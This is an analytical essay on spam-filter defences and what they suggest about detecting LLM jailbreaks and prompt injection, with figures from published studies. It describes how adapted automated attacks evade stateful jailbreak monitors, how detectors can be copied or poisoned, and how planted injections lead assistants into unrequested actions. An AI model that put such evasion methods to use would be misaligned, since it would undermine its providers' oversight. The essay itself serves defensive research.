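The maximum entropy filter is harder to beat than naive Bayes when attackers get no feedback, but easier when they can test words, because they will find the few words to which it gives strongly negative weights. Lowd and Meek tried training the maximum entropy filter to use smaller weights. The attacker then needed 60% to 100% more words and up to three times as many test messages, but the filter was still easier to beat than naive Bayes.

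Most of the benefit comes from the first few thousand test messages. Sending about 65,000 more against a maximum entropy filter reduces the number of words the attacker must add to each spam message by only 11. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much spam the word list will get through. Lowd and Meek thought it reasonable to send 100,000 test messages to get 10 million messages past a filter, but thought 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts.

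### Noisy and random answers

A filter could sometimes give wrong answers to confuse the attacker, but Lowd and Meek point out that the attacker can repeat the test. If each answer has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the majority of five answers is wrong less than 1% of the time. The attacker has to send five times as many messages, while the filter makes mistakes on 10% of everyone else's mail. Adding noise only near the threshold would do less damage, but the attacker could then infer from inconsistent answers that a message was close to getting through.

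Another approach is to train several filters and pick one at random for each message. Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, first proved that an attacker can efficiently copy any single filter that the defender was able to train efficiently. The filter's decisions serve as labelled examples, and the attacker can train on them just as the defender trained on spam. With two filters, the copy can't be perfect. If they disagree on a share Δ of messages and the defender uses the first with probability p, the copy's error rate is

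Δ × min(p, 1 − p)

which is highest when p is 1/2. But using the less accurate filter half the time also means more mistakes on ordinary mail.

Vorobeychik and Li found that the defender should usually either choose between the two filters with equal probability or always use the more accurate one. Equal probability is best against targeted attacks, where the attacker crafts a particular message to get past a filter, even if one filter is more accurate. Always using the more accurate filter is usually best against indiscriminate attacks. They consider ordinary spam closer to an indiscriminate attack, but trying to get one forbidden answer from a chatbot seems closer to a targeted one.

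Randomizing may achieve very little even where it is the best policy. In the model, a targeted attack succeeds with probability 1 − Δ/2, where Δ is the share of messages on which the two filters disagree. Filters with error rates of 1% and 3% can disagree on at most 4% of messages, so the attack still succeeds at least 98% of the time. More accurate filters disagree less, so randomizing between them is less useful. In experiments on Enron email, the advantage of randomizing faded as the filters had more training data.

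The 98% figure assumes that the two filters disagree about attacks as rarely as they do about ordinary messages. Two very different detectors, such as one based on perplexity and one on embeddings, might disagree about attacks much more often. But if a prompt gets past only one of the detectors and the service picks between them at random each time, a chatbot user who keeps resending it will get through in two attempts on average.

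### Immediate feedback from chatbots

Chatbot users can see at once from a refusal that a prompt failed, so they don't need a web bug. Prompt detectors generally do badly against attackers who adapt to them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports success rates above 90% against three detectors when the attack could use their verdicts and confidence scores. A service can at least keep the scores secret, but it can't hide whether it answered, because users need the answer.

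A provider can limit how many prompts each account sends. Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, tested two automated attacks, PAIR and Boundary Point Jailbreaking (BPJ), whose only feedback was whether the defence blocked each prompt. For each forbidden request, they allowed PAIR up to 9,600 prompts and BPJ up to 250,000. With a limit of 1,000 prompts a day, a single account would need about 10 days to use up the first allowance and 250 days for the second. An attacker with 250 accounts could use up either in a day, so the protection depends on how hard it is to open accounts.

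A service can also look for signs that someone is testing its filter. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recommends watching for repeated attempts to get around refusals. It also suggests looking for surges of nearly identical prompts, though as a sign that someone is trying to run up computing costs. The paper does not measure how well either signal works.

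### Detectors that remember past queries

The idea of detecting attacks from a history of queries comes from research on image classifiers. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) built a detector that stored each account's recent images as embeddings and computed the average distance from each new image to the 50 most similar earlier ones. If this distance was too small, the detector raised an alarm and the provider would close the account. They set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of ordinary images.

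Two existing attacks still found images that fooled the classifier, but they set off 288 and 6,377 alarms on average. Both averaged about 51 queries per alarm, which is almost the minimum, because the detector needs 50 earlier images before it can raise an alarm. If each alarm closed an account, an attacker would need hundreds or thousands of accounts to fool the classifier once. Chen and colleagues also suggested waiting for a random number of queries before closing an account, so that the attacker wouldn't know which query had set off the alarm.

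Even when they disguised the images, the attacks still set off at least 100 alarms on average. But *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) later broke defences of this type with attacks that first measured how different their queries had to be to avoid detection. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) warns that such a detector may also flag ordinary use, such as a series of stills from a security camera.

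Harmless near-duplicates are much more common on a chatbot, where many people ask for help with the same homework or software error, so similarity alone does not justify blocking a prompt. Sabolić and colleagues tested a system that uses a second language model and is meant to address this problem.

One language model first checks each prompt separately. The system also uses the prompt's embedding to add the prompt to the most similar group of earlier prompts from all users, or starts a new group if none is similar enough. Once a group contains five prompts, a second model reads a sample of them together and judges whether they are part of an attack. If it flags them, the system blocks every later prompt that falls into that group.

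The table shows how many of 35 harmful requests each attack got past the defence.

| Attack | No memory | With memory | With memory, after adapting the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPJ | 77% | 0% | 97% to 100% |
| PAIR | 80% | 9% | 100% |

Memory worked very well against attacks that weren't designed to evade it. The adapted attacks either kept the system from grouping their prompts together or misled the model that judged the groups. They succeeded more often than the original attacks had without memory, probably because the same changes also helped against the first check. Attackers didn't need to know the exact embedding model. The attack that avoided grouping still succeeded on at least 89% of requests with a substitute model.

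Sabolić and colleagues tested a defence they had built from general-purpose models, and a classifier trained for the task might do better. They also counted an attack as successful if the defence let the harmful request through, without checking whether a chatbot would have answered it.

The system blocked 3.5% of harmless prompts, ten times the 0.35% it blocked without memory. An attacker could make this worse by getting ordinary topics blocked. Doing so with 250 prompts, 0.1% of the traffic, raised the false-positive rate by another 5.2 percentage points. A provider might do better to check prompts in a suspicious group more closely than to block them all.

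Some evidence suggests that memory also helps against human attackers. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built the original version of this system to catch cyberattacks split across accounts. Six testers spent two months trying to defeat it. To the researchers' surprise, it also helped catch ordinary jailbreaks, because the testers kept reusing variants of earlier prompts. It flagged prompts more often as related activity built up across sessions.

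### Hosted services and open models

Blocking remote images has no equivalent for direct jailbreaks, because the user always sees the result. It applies better to indirect prompt injection, where an attacker plants an instruction in a document that an assistant reads. If the assistant automatically loads images or links from the document, the attacker could learn that it processed the instruction. Blocking those requests would remove that signal, although the attacker could still test the instruction on their own account with the same assistant.

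Rate limits and memory are more useful to a hosted service, which receives the attacker's test prompts and can slow down the search or make it more expensive. The results with adapted attacks suggest that these measures probably won't stop a determined attacker, but stopping casual attackers and unmodified attack programs is still worthwhile.

These limits don't work for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Attackers can test prompts on their own computers, where no provider counts or records them. If the detector is also public, they can read its exact score instead of seeing only a refusal, or run the model without it. Chen and colleagues say their approach isn't feasible when the attacker has the model, because the defender can't see what the attacker computes offline.

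Attackers can also develop prompts on open models and then use them against hosted ones, as they did with GCG suffixes. The hosted service receives only the finished prompt, so it has no series of near-duplicates to detect. Keeping its detector private makes this preparation harder. An attacker could still train a copy from the detector's decisions, as Vorobeychik and Li's theorem implies, but would have to collect those decisions through the service, where rate limits apply.

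## Retraining, poisoning and who supplies the labels

A filter's owner can answer a new attack by collecting examples of it and retraining the filter. Lowd and Meek considered several defences against good-word attacks and found only frequent retraining effective.

### How good words stop working

In the invented mortgage example, "meeting" occurred in 1% of spam and 8% of legitimate mail, so its weight was −3. If spammers add the word to so many messages that 16% of spam contains it, retraining changes the weight to log₂(16 ÷ 8) = +1. The word then makes a message look slightly more like spam.

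Lowd and Meek tested retraining on their Hotmail filters. They gave the attacker lists of 1,000 good words, found by sending test messages, and added random words from a list to each spam message until it got through. If 100 words weren't enough, they kept the original message. They prepared 5,000 messages this way, leaving the legitimate ones unchanged, and added them to the 500,000 training messages, in multiple copies to give them more weight. Then they tested the retrained filters on another 5,000 messages. The table shows the change in the amount of spam blocked, relative to the original filter with no attack.

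| Filter | Attacker's word list | Attack before retraining | Attack after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | First good words found | −62.5% | +0.02% |
| Naive Bayes | Best good words found | −87.2% | +1.4% |
| Maximum entropy | First good words found | −99.8% | +0.3% |
| Maximum entropy | Best good words found | −99.9% | −0.15% |

Retraining undid almost all of the damage, even for the maximum-entropy filter, which had blocked almost nothing under attack. But the attacker used the same word list before and after retraining. Lowd and Meek wrote that they assumed, and hoped, that a filter's owner could retrain faster than spammers could find new lists. That isn't certain, since the quicker search found 100 good words with fewer than 1,000 test messages in over 60% of runs. They also chose the number of copies that worked best on the test data, which probably makes the results look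 slightly better than they should.

### Spam written to mislead the filter

Retraining also gives spammers a way to influence the filter. A 2004 blog post from Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, described Bayesian filters as "trained by the bad guys". A spammer could put a chosen word in a lot of spam, and once users had marked those messages as spam, their filters would start blocking legitimate mail that contained it. According to the post, this should work best with a word that was about to become common, such as "Fahrenheit" just before the release of Michael Moore's film. It would be harder with a word that already appeared many times in a user's legitimate mail.

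In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues measured how much damage such poisoning could do to SpamBayes. They imagined an organisation that regularly retrained the filter on everyone's incoming mail. The attacker could write any text in the body of an email but could not choose the headers, and the organisation correctly labelled every attack email as spam.

Nelson and colleagues' first attack used emails containing a whole dictionary. SpamBayes counts how many messages contain a word, so each word had to appear only once per email to start looking suspicious. The most effective realistic version used the 90,000 most common words from Usenet discussions. When 101 of these emails were among about 10,000 training messages, SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate mail, and the researchers thought most users would gain nothing from keeping the filter on. But about 200 of these emails contained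 6.4 times as many words as all the other training mail combined, so an administrator who looked at message sizes would have noticed them.

In the second attack, called a focused attack, the attacker tries to hide one particular email. For example, a dishonest contractor could send the victim spam full of a competitor's company, product and employee names, so that the filter would later hide the competitor's bid. The attack emails need far fewer words than a dictionary. Nelson and colleagues tried this on 20 target emails, sending 300 attack messages to an inbox of 5,000. When the attacker guessed only 30% of the words in the target, SpamBayes changed its classification of 60% of the targets.

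More careful labelling would not prevent either attack, because the attack emails really are spam. Nelson and colleagues instead proposed testing each message before training on it, a defence they called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI). It works as follows:

1. Draw 20 training messages and 50 test messages at random from mail already in the collection.
2. Train one filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the new message.
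3. Count how many more mistakes the second filter makes on the 50 test messages.
4. Repeat this five times, and discard the new message if the average damage is too large.

Each dictionary attack email made the filter misjudge at least 6.8 more legitimate messages on average, while each of 120 ordinary spam messages made it misjudge at most 4.4 more. A threshold between these numbers rejected all the attack emails and no ordinary spam.

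RONI requires several small rounds of training and testing for every message the filter might learn from. The gap between 4.4 and 6.8 is also fairly narrow, so a stricter threshold, meant to catch subtler poison, would soon reject ordinary spam the filter needs as examples. RONI also could not detect focused attacks, because they make the filter misclassify an email that hasn't arrived yet, so the test messages show no harm.

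Nelson and colleagues also tried recalculating the filter's thresholds after each round of training, since a dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail. This kept legitimate mail out of the spam folder, but when 1% of the training messages were poisoned, the filter labelled almost all spam "unsure", leaving users to sort it by hand.

### The dispute over whether poisoning was real

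Two years before these experiments, Graham-Cumming reviewed a public argument about whether poisoning worked. People's opinions depended largely on what they sold. Postini and Cloudmark, whose filters were not Bayesian, said it worked. Process Software, which sold a Bayesian filter, said it had little or no effect, and Graham had argued that spammers couldn't guess the words they needed. The argument was confused partly because people used "poisoning" both for padding a message to get it delivered and for corrupting what the filter learns.

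The best evidence for the second kind came from Stern and colleagues, who in 2004 added 100 common English words to the body of every spam message in a collection of 481 spam and 2,412 legitimate emails. The precision of their simplest filter fell from 84.7% to 67.1%, which implies that the share of legitimate mail it wrongly flagged rose from roughly 3.6% to 9.8%. It caught all of the spam, slightly more than before.

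Because of that last result, Stern and colleagues doubted that spammers would do this. Poisoned spam is easier to catch, so spammers would have to give up deliveries in the hope of making everyone's filters useless. Any large spammer who left out the common words would get more mail through than the rest. They compared this to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others. They also noted that a filter with a long history of clean mail would change only slowly.

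Graham-Cumming tested another way to poison a filter. He flooded it with spam messages that each contained a unique, meaningless word, to dilute the evidence from real spam words. It took 341,700 extra messages to get 101 more spam messages delivered. He concluded that poisoning was "real, but either impractical or defeatable".

A few months later he helped find a much easier attack, which relied on POPFile counting every repetition of a word (Guillion and Graham-Cumming, 2006, *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack*). A spam message got through if it repeated 1,000 times a word that was slightly more typical of legitimate email than of spam. When the user corrected the mistake, as the filter's makers asked, POPFile added 1,000 to the word's spam count. After three such corrections, for "thanks", "next" and "end", it classified a friendly email containing all three words as spam. The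 researchers had picked the words to match that email. Limiting how often a word counts in one message would stop the attack.

These studies show what spammers could have done, but none found a spammer deliberately corrupting a filter. Graham-Cumming's verdict seems about right for advertisers, who want their own messages delivered. It fits the focused attack less well, because someone who wants to block one email can do it with a few hundred messages and without other spammers' cooperation.

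### Training on attacks made in advance

A defender can keep outsiders' examples out of the training data by generating its own attacks to train on, which is called adversarial training. These attacks are easy to label, because a spam message with a few extra tokens added is still spam.

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) used spam filtering as one of its tests, training language models of many sizes to classify emails. Size hardly mattered on ordinary mail, where models in the Pythia family had an accuracy of at least 98.0% at 7.6 million parameters and 99.0% at 11.6 billion. The researchers then used the GCG attack to add 10 tokens to each email and counted how often a correct answer became wrong. Larger models were not reliably harder to fool, and on the spam task a model with 6.7 billion parameters did worse than one with 124 million.

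Adversarial training helped models of all sizes, while scale by itself did little for robustness on this task. In each round, Howe and colleagues trained the model on 1,000 examples that included fresh attacks against it. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach the same level of robustness, but they used more computation overall because each example took more computation to process. They were also often better at resisting a kind of attack they hadn't trained on.

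Attackers still had the advantage, because when both sides doubled their computation, the attack success rate rose for every model size in the study. The advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues think it might eventually reverse. Their main attack was stronger than the attacks most services face, since it had access to the model's internals and tailored the added tokens to each email.

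Adversarial training covers only the kinds of attack the defender knows how to produce. The defender has to find other kinds in its traffic.

### Detectors that label their own training data

*JailbreaksOverTime* (April 2025) studied how quickly jailbreak detectors become outdated. Its data run from February to December 2023 and contain 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts. The harmless prompts came from real chatbot users. To simulate real use, the researchers created 3,000 of the jailbreaks by combining separate harmful requests with 76 prompts from a jailbreak-sharing website, choosing popular and trending prompts more often.

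A detector trained on the first month initially missed 0.2% of jailbreaks, but nine months later it missed 5.5%. The researchers then tried retraining it every week. In one version, people labelled all the new prompts. In the other, called self-training, the previous week's detector labelled them, and the next detector trained on those labels as if they were correct.

Starting with a month of human labels, self-training raised average recall from 95.8% to 99.7% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the same recall as retraining with human labels. It was less reliable when it started with less than a month of human labels, as this comparison at a false-positive rate of 0.3% shows.

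| Weekly retraining | Recall, first month labelled by people | Recall, only first week labelled by people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9% | 95.5% |
| With human labels | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| With the detector's own labels | 99.8% | 97.3% |

One detector was trained on one week of labels and then retrained on its own predictions, so its mistakes were treated as correct labels. At a false-positive rate of 1%, its recall was 97.5%, slightly lower than the 98.0% of a detector that was never retrained.

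These results would probably be worse on a real service, where attacks are much rarer. In the dataset, one prompt in six is a jailbreak. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the detector would wrongly label about 20 harmless prompts as jailbreaks and correctly label almost 3,900 attacks, so more than 99% of its "jailbreak" labels would be right. On a service with 100 attacks in a million prompts, the same detector would wrongly label about 1,000 harmless prompts and correctly label about 100 attacks, so more than 90% of its "jailbreak" labels would be wrong. The next detector would train on these labels, so the provider would have to keep only the most confident ones or pay people to check them.

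The study also assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector. Its jailbreaks changed gradually, and many were the same prompt with a different request, so each week's detector had usually been trained on something similar. The detector caught only 14% of successful GCG prompts and 10% of successful AutoDAN prompts, two kinds of automated attack that weren't in the data.

For new attacks like these, the researchers built a second system, which gets its labels from the chatbot's behaviour. When a prompt produces a harmful answer, the system separates the harmful request from the surrounding text and tries the surrounding text with ten other harmful requests. If the new answers contain at least five different kinds of harm, it labels the prompt a jailbreak. The system caught 79% of the successful GCG prompts and 51% of the AutoDAN ones without training on either. But it wrongly flagged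 1% of harmless prompts, and the researchers suggest using it to show possible new attacks to human analysts, not to retrain the detector automatically.

### Updating from a single example

A provider may not need many examples of a new jailbreak to train a detector to catch it. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) started with one successful example of each of six types of attack. They had a language model write up to 1,000 variations on each example that asked for other harmful things in the same style, then retrained Llama Guard 2 on the results. This cut the attacks' success rate by a factor of more than 240, and the success rate of modified versions by a factor of more than 15.

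Much of the improvement came from the variations. When the researchers trained Llama Guard on copies of the single example instead, the attacks succeeded 12% of the time on average, compared with about 1.3% with all the variations. A logistic regression on embeddings also improved, but it was less effective against the modified attacks.

Peng and colleagues warn that this approach depends on finding the first example quickly. It suits misuse that takes many conversations, because the provider can fix the weakness before much harm is done, but it would be too late if a single answer could cause a disaster.

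A commercial version has been running since April 2026. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the security company Sangfor updates its detector. The company learns of failures from customers, its own testers, online forums and new research. It also looks for clusters of at least 30 conversations whose embeddings are far from all the training data. Staff confirm each problem and spend about two hours preparing examples. Language models then write about 4,000 training prompts, and the company retrains the detector. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 when people did most of the work. In the first two months the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed on an attack in a language that the models couldn't write well enough to produce good examples.

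Half of the new training prompts are harmless, and depending on the threat, some or all of these closely resemble the harmful ones. This keeps the detector from repeating the retrained DeBERTa classifier's mistake of treating a format as a sign of attack. Sangfor's original detector flagged 67% of harmless role-play prompts. After an update, it flagged 1.7% of them and caught 97.7% of harmful role-play prompts.

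Before releasing an update, the system checks that the new version does well on the new threat and hasn't become much worse on any earlier one. RONI applies a similar test to single messages. Both tests can detect a drop in performance only on the kinds of text that the defender has already collected.

Fast updates make bad examples more dangerous, because a language model that turns one real attack into 1,000 training prompts will also turn one misleading example into 1,000. *Rapid Poison* (2026) tested the rapid-response method with Llama Guard 4 and found that 1% poisoning made the model reject nearly all harmless prompts in a chosen format, with little effect on prompts in other formats.

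### Why nobody reports a successful jailbreak

Email providers get many of their labels free, from recipients who report spam. Spammers can't avoid this, because they make money by reaching many people, and any recipient who reports a message gives the provider another labeled example.

A successful jailbreak produces no complaint, because only the attacker has seen the answer. Users have a reason to complain when a detector blocks a harmless prompt, so most of the feedback a provider gets is about false positives. Retraining on complaints alone would make the detector more and more permissive. Attackers could make it even more permissive by claiming that their blocked prompts were harmless.

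The missing labels have to come from people or programs that look for attacks. Red teams, people hired or invited to attack a system, are useful because they have a reason to report their successes. Anthropic tested its classifiers with thousands of hours of red teaming. *Constitutional Classifiers* describes instructions for a language model to grade an answer by how many topics on a prepared list it covers, which distinguishes a useful forbidden answer from a vague one. But red teams find the attacks they think of, which may not be the ones criminals use.

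This delays the defence. Sangfor can update its detector within a day, but only after someone notices the problem, and a jailbreak that one person uses quietly could go unnoticed for months. Lowd and Meek's hope that the filter would adapt faster than the attacker is therefore harder to justify for jailbreaks. Retraining should still work well against prompts that people share publicly, since the provider can read the same websites.

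How easily an attacker can poison a detector depends on where the provider gets its labels. A detector that learns only from examples the provider's staff have confirmed is much harder to mislead than a spam filter that learns from all incoming mail, because anyone can send mail to the filter. Ming and colleagues say they keep the human check partly for this reason, although it slows them down. Automatic labelling removes some of that protection. *GuardrailAgent*, for example, can update itself weekly or monthly from public jailbreak datasets, which it selects partly by popularity. Popularity is weak evidence that a dataset's labels are right, and an attacker could publish a dataset too.

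Indirect prompt injection does have victims who would report it if they noticed. A user who finds that an assistant sent an email they never asked for can report the email, but probably can't say which web page or document caused it, so the provider has to trace the source. The provider can compare what the assistant did with what the user requested, which is an advantage it doesn't have when looking for jailbreaks.

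The risk of poisoning with these injections is closer to the risk with email. If a provider trains its detector on injections collected from the web, an attacker can add to the collection without opening an account. For example, a company could fill its injections with a competitor's product names, hoping the detector would learn to block honest pages about those products. This would be a focused attack like the one on the rival bid, and a check of overall accuracy would probably miss it for the same reason.

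## Sender reputation and authentication in email

Even after retraining, a filter classifies text that the spammer wrote. Email filters therefore also check where a message came from, which is harder to change than its wording. In Josten and Weis's test, the message's origin identified most of the reworded spam.

A sender's past mail is good evidence of whether its new mail is spam, because most senders are consistent. In *Exploiting Network Structure for Proactive Spam Mitigation*, Venkataraman, Sen and colleagues studied 166 days of mail to a company site with about 700 mailboxes in 2006. On any given day, nearly 90% of the sending addresses sent almost nothing but spam, and at most 2% sent a real mixture of spam and legitimate mail. Among addresses with at most 20% spam, the 5% that appeared on ten or more days sent almost 87% of the group's legitimate mail. The study counted as spam every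 connection that a blocklist refused, so the blocklists themselves may explain part of the consistency.

Checking the sender also uses few computing resources, because a server can refuse a message before receiving it. *Detecting Spammers via Aggregated Historical Data Set* (Menahem and Puzis, 2012) estimated that with frequently updated lists of good and bad senders, a large provider could avoid inspecting the content of about four in five messages.

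### From connection to inbox

To deliver a message, the sending server connects to the receiving server, which sees the sender's IP address (the number that identifies a machine on the internet). This address is hard to fake because the receiving server's replies go to it, but everything else is easy to fake. *A Survey of Learning-Based Techniques of Email Spam Filtering* (Blanzieri and Bryl, 2008) points out that SMTP, the standard method of sending email, has no reliable way to check who a message is from.

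The receiving server first looks up the sending server's IP address in one or more blocklists, and it can refuse the connection if the address is listed. Blocklists began as lists of open relays, servers that would forward anyone's mail. *The Death of Decentralization in SMTP* (2022) describes how administrators shared the lists through DNS, the internet's directory of domain names.

A blocklist entry is evidence that the address has sent spam before, but the current message may be innocent, especially if several organisations share the address. Blocklists also miss new sources. *Detecting Spammers with SNARE* (Hao, Syed and colleagues, 2009) cites earlier findings that roughly 10% of each day's spam senders had not appeared before, and that up to 20% of the spam sent to trap addresses came from senders that were not on any blocklist.

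The next check is SPF (Sender Policy Framework). The owner of a domain publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. The receiving server takes the domain from the message's return address, which recipients don't normally see, and checks whether the connecting server is on that domain's list. Legitimate mail can fail this check after someone forwards it, because the forwarding server isn't on the list.

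With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending server digitally signs the message with a secret key, and the receiving server checks the signature with a public key that the domain's owner has published. A valid signature proves that someone with the secret key signed the message and that nobody has changed the signed parts since.

A scammer who owns mailer.example can pass SPF and DKIM with that domain and still write shop.example in the From line, which is what the recipient sees. DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance) closes this gap by requiring SPF or DKIM to succeed for the domain in the From line. The owner of shop.example can ask other servers to reject messages that fail, put them in the spam folder, or just report them.

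| Check | What a pass proves | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | The address is not on the list | Whether the address is too new to be on it |
| SPF | The domain in the return address allows this server to send its mail | Whether the From line is genuine |
| DKIM | The signing domain's key signed this message | Whether the From line names the same domain |
| DMARC | The domain in the From line passed SPF or DKIM | Whether the domain's owner is honest |

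None of these checks identifies the person who wrote the message. A provider may ask its users for a password before they send mail, but the recipient can't verify that it did, according to *SoK* (2018), a survey of email security.

Authentication works best against forgeries of well-known domains. In 2008, Gmail began rejecting all mail that claimed to be from PayPal or eBay but failed the signature check. Taylor (2008), in *Fighting phishing with eBay and PayPal*, explains that this was possible because both companies had worked to sign all their mail. If they had signed only some of it, a missing signature would have been much weaker evidence of forgery. The rule can't stop a scammer who registers a similar-looking domain and signs mail from it correctly.

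Spammers can authenticate their own domains too, as Redmond magazine (2005) warned. *Towards sender accountability on email infrastructure using sender identity and reputation management* (Singaraju, 2009) reports early experiments in which about 89% of the sender identities that used SPF or DKIM belonged to spammers. This counts identities, not messages, and spammers go through many identities, so it doesn't mean that 89% of authenticated mail was spam. But a filter clearly can't accept a message just because its sender is authenticated.

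### Gmail's reputation score

Once a filter has verified a sender's domain, it can look up what that domain has sent before. *Sender Reputation in a Large Webmail Service* (Taylor, 2006) describes how Gmail did this with SPF and DomainKeys, the predecessor of DKIM. When a domain had published no SPF list, Gmail guessed which servers belonged to it. According to a summary of the paper in *Gmail's spam filtering* (Metro, 2007), Gmail could authenticate 74% of legitimate mail and about 40% of spam this way.

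Each domain's reputation was a percentage, from 0 for a domain that sent only spam to 100 for one that sent none. Gmail calculated it from how its filter had classified the domain's earlier messages and from users' clicks on "Report Spam" and "Not Spam". The simplest formula that fits this description is

reputation = 100 × (messages delivered to the inbox − those reported as spam + those rescued from the spam folder) ÷ all messages

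Here are three invented domains that each sent 10,000 messages:

| Domain | Delivered to the inbox | Reported as spam | Rescued from the spam folder | Reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 9,800 | 50 | 100 | 98.5 |
| Careless newsletter | 8,000 | 1,500 | 200 | 67 |
| Spammer | 500 | 300 | 0 | 2 |

Metro gives 5 and 80 as example thresholds. With these, Gmail would deliver the bank's next message to the inbox, put the spammer's in the spam folder, and send the newsletter's to a statistical filter that scores the content. A user's own past choices about a sender seem to have overridden the general score.

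Most real domains scored near one end of the reputation scale. *Email blackmail is unnecessary* (Buchheit, 2007) quotes Taylor as reporting that spammy domains clustered around zero and good ones were mostly between 90 and 100. eBay scored 98.2, high enough for Gmail to whitelist it. Many of the messages from domains in the middle came from legitimate bulk senders with poor sending practices.

One problem Taylor lists is that some users read their Gmail in a separate mail program and never click the spam buttons. Metro adds that the paper doesn't explain what Gmail did with mail it couldn't authenticate, which included 26% of legitimate messages.

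Taylor was confident that the domains with reputations near zero were spammy, because otherwise users would have moved their mail out of the spam folder. But Taylor and two colleagues later noted that many users hardly ever open that folder. A legitimate domain whose mail starts out there could therefore keep a reputation near zero.

Missing reports can also help spammers. If the filter delivers all of a new spam campaign and only 10% of recipients report it, the formula gives the sender a reputation of 90. Taylor and colleagues describe the same danger in training, where most messages of a new kind of spam could enter the data as legitimate mail if fewer than half of the recipients report it. Google used rules of thumb to choose which messages to train on, and combined its few user labels with a much larger amount of unlabelled mail.

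By then, Google tracked the reputations of IP addresses as well as domains, and these reputations could change very quickly. Messages from sources with very low reputations went straight to the spam folder. For other messages, reputation was one input to the rest of the filter. Google now describes domain reputation as one of thousands of signals.

### Judging a sender without reading the mail

A reputation system like Gmail's needs a history of messages from the same sender. Hao and colleagues wanted to score senders much sooner, sometimes from the first packet of data, so they built SNARE, which uses 13 features that describe how a message arrives instead of what it contains.

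Five of these are available as soon as a server connects:

- the network operator that the sender's address belongs to
- the distance between sender and recipient
- how close the sender's IP address is, numerically, to those of other mail senders
- how common spam is, relative to legitimate mail, at that time of day
- whether the sending machine accepts connections on ports that mail servers normally use

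Two more features are the number of recipients and the length of the message. The other six are the averages and standard deviations of distance, recipients and length over the previous 24 hours.

The distance a message travelled, the closeness of senders' IP addresses and the sender's open ports helped identify spam because spammers mostly used botnets, networks of home computers they had infected. About 90% of legitimate messages travelled 2,500 miles or less, compared with 28% of spam. Infected computers often had IP addresses close together. 90% of spamming addresses had none of the usual mail ports open, but so did 55% of legitimate addresses, so this feature could not reliably identify spam alone.

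Hao and colleagues used 14 days of logs from the security company McAfee, covering about 25 million messages a day. They repeatedly trained SNARE on three days of mail and tested it on the next day's mail. Each time, they set the threshold so that SNARE caught 70% of spam, about as much as blocklists caught.

| Information available to SNARE | False-positive rate at 70% recall |
|---|---|
| Network operator only | 0.76% |
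| First packet | 0.44% |
| First packet and message details | 0.29% |
| All features, including the past 24 hours | 0.20% |
| All features, plus a whitelist of 50 network operators | 0.14% |
| All features, addresses absent from the training data | 5.2% |

The labels came from McAfee's scores, and the test left out every message with an uncertain score, so results on all mail would probably be worse. Hao and colleagues considered even a 0.2% false positive rate too high for SNARE to replace other filters. They suggested running it first to decide which messages get slower checks.

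Spammers can change any of these features, but usually with some drawback. Varying message length is easy. They could get around the distance feature by making each infected computer send only to nearby recipients, but then a botnet spread across the world could no longer aim all its machines at one region.

Menahem and Puzis relied more on the history of each IP address. They used a week of logs from a large European provider, covering 9.5 million messages that had already passed its blocklist, and tracked how each address behaved over several periods. Their system caught more than 94% of the remaining spam with under 0.5% false positives. But the labels came from the provider's content filter, so the test measured how well an address's history predicted that filter's labels, including any mistakes.

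### Sharing reputations

Small organisations receive mail from too few senders to build good reputations themselves. In one year, Singaraju found, a small organisation collected scores for about 105,000 IP addresses, while an email provider collected 12 million. Singaraju and Kang (2007), in *RepuScore*, proposed that organisations pool their scores. Each one updates its score for a sender at regular intervals:

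new score = α × old score + (1 − α) × share of the sender's recent mail that was legitimate

Scores range from 0 to 1, and α determines how much the past counts. If a sender with a score of 0.95 starts sending only spam, its score falls to 0.855 after one interval when α is 0.9, but to 0.475 when α is 0.5. A low α makes scores drop faster after such a change, but it also lets a spammer's score recover faster. A later version of the formula made scores rise slowly and fall quickly.

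A central authority combines the organisations' scores. Spammers could set up fake organisations to praise each other, so the authority gives more weight to reports from organisations with good reputations and ignores those below a threshold. Singaraju reports that the system classified 97.8% of email correctly in a trial at three organisations.

### How spammers got around reputation

Botnets gave spammers many IP addresses, so each had to send only a few messages. Blocklist operators responded by listing whole ranges of home internet connections, since home computers don't normally deliver mail directly to other people's servers. Mueller (2015), a founder of the email company Fastmail, writes in *Dec 17* that this made botnets much less useful.

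Spammers then began breaking into web servers, often through flaws in software such as WordPress. Many of these servers already sent legitimate mail, so their addresses had good reputations. Spammers also spread their mail over many sources and varied its content, a method called snowshoe spam. Menahem and Puzis describe how spammers can get a reputable address by taking over one that used to belong to a legitimate company's mail server.

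Some large filters keep reputations for the links and domains in a message as well as for its sender, and a good or bad reputation can spread from one to another. Once filters scored domains, spammers registered new ones and tried to give them good reputations. In Fastmail's logs, Mueller often saw a new domain first appear in a few messages sent through reputable email providers. Seconds later, the spammer's own servers began sending a lot of mail from the same domain, all with valid SPF and DKIM. Mueller thought the spammers wanted the domain to pick up some of the providers' good reputation before users had time to report it.

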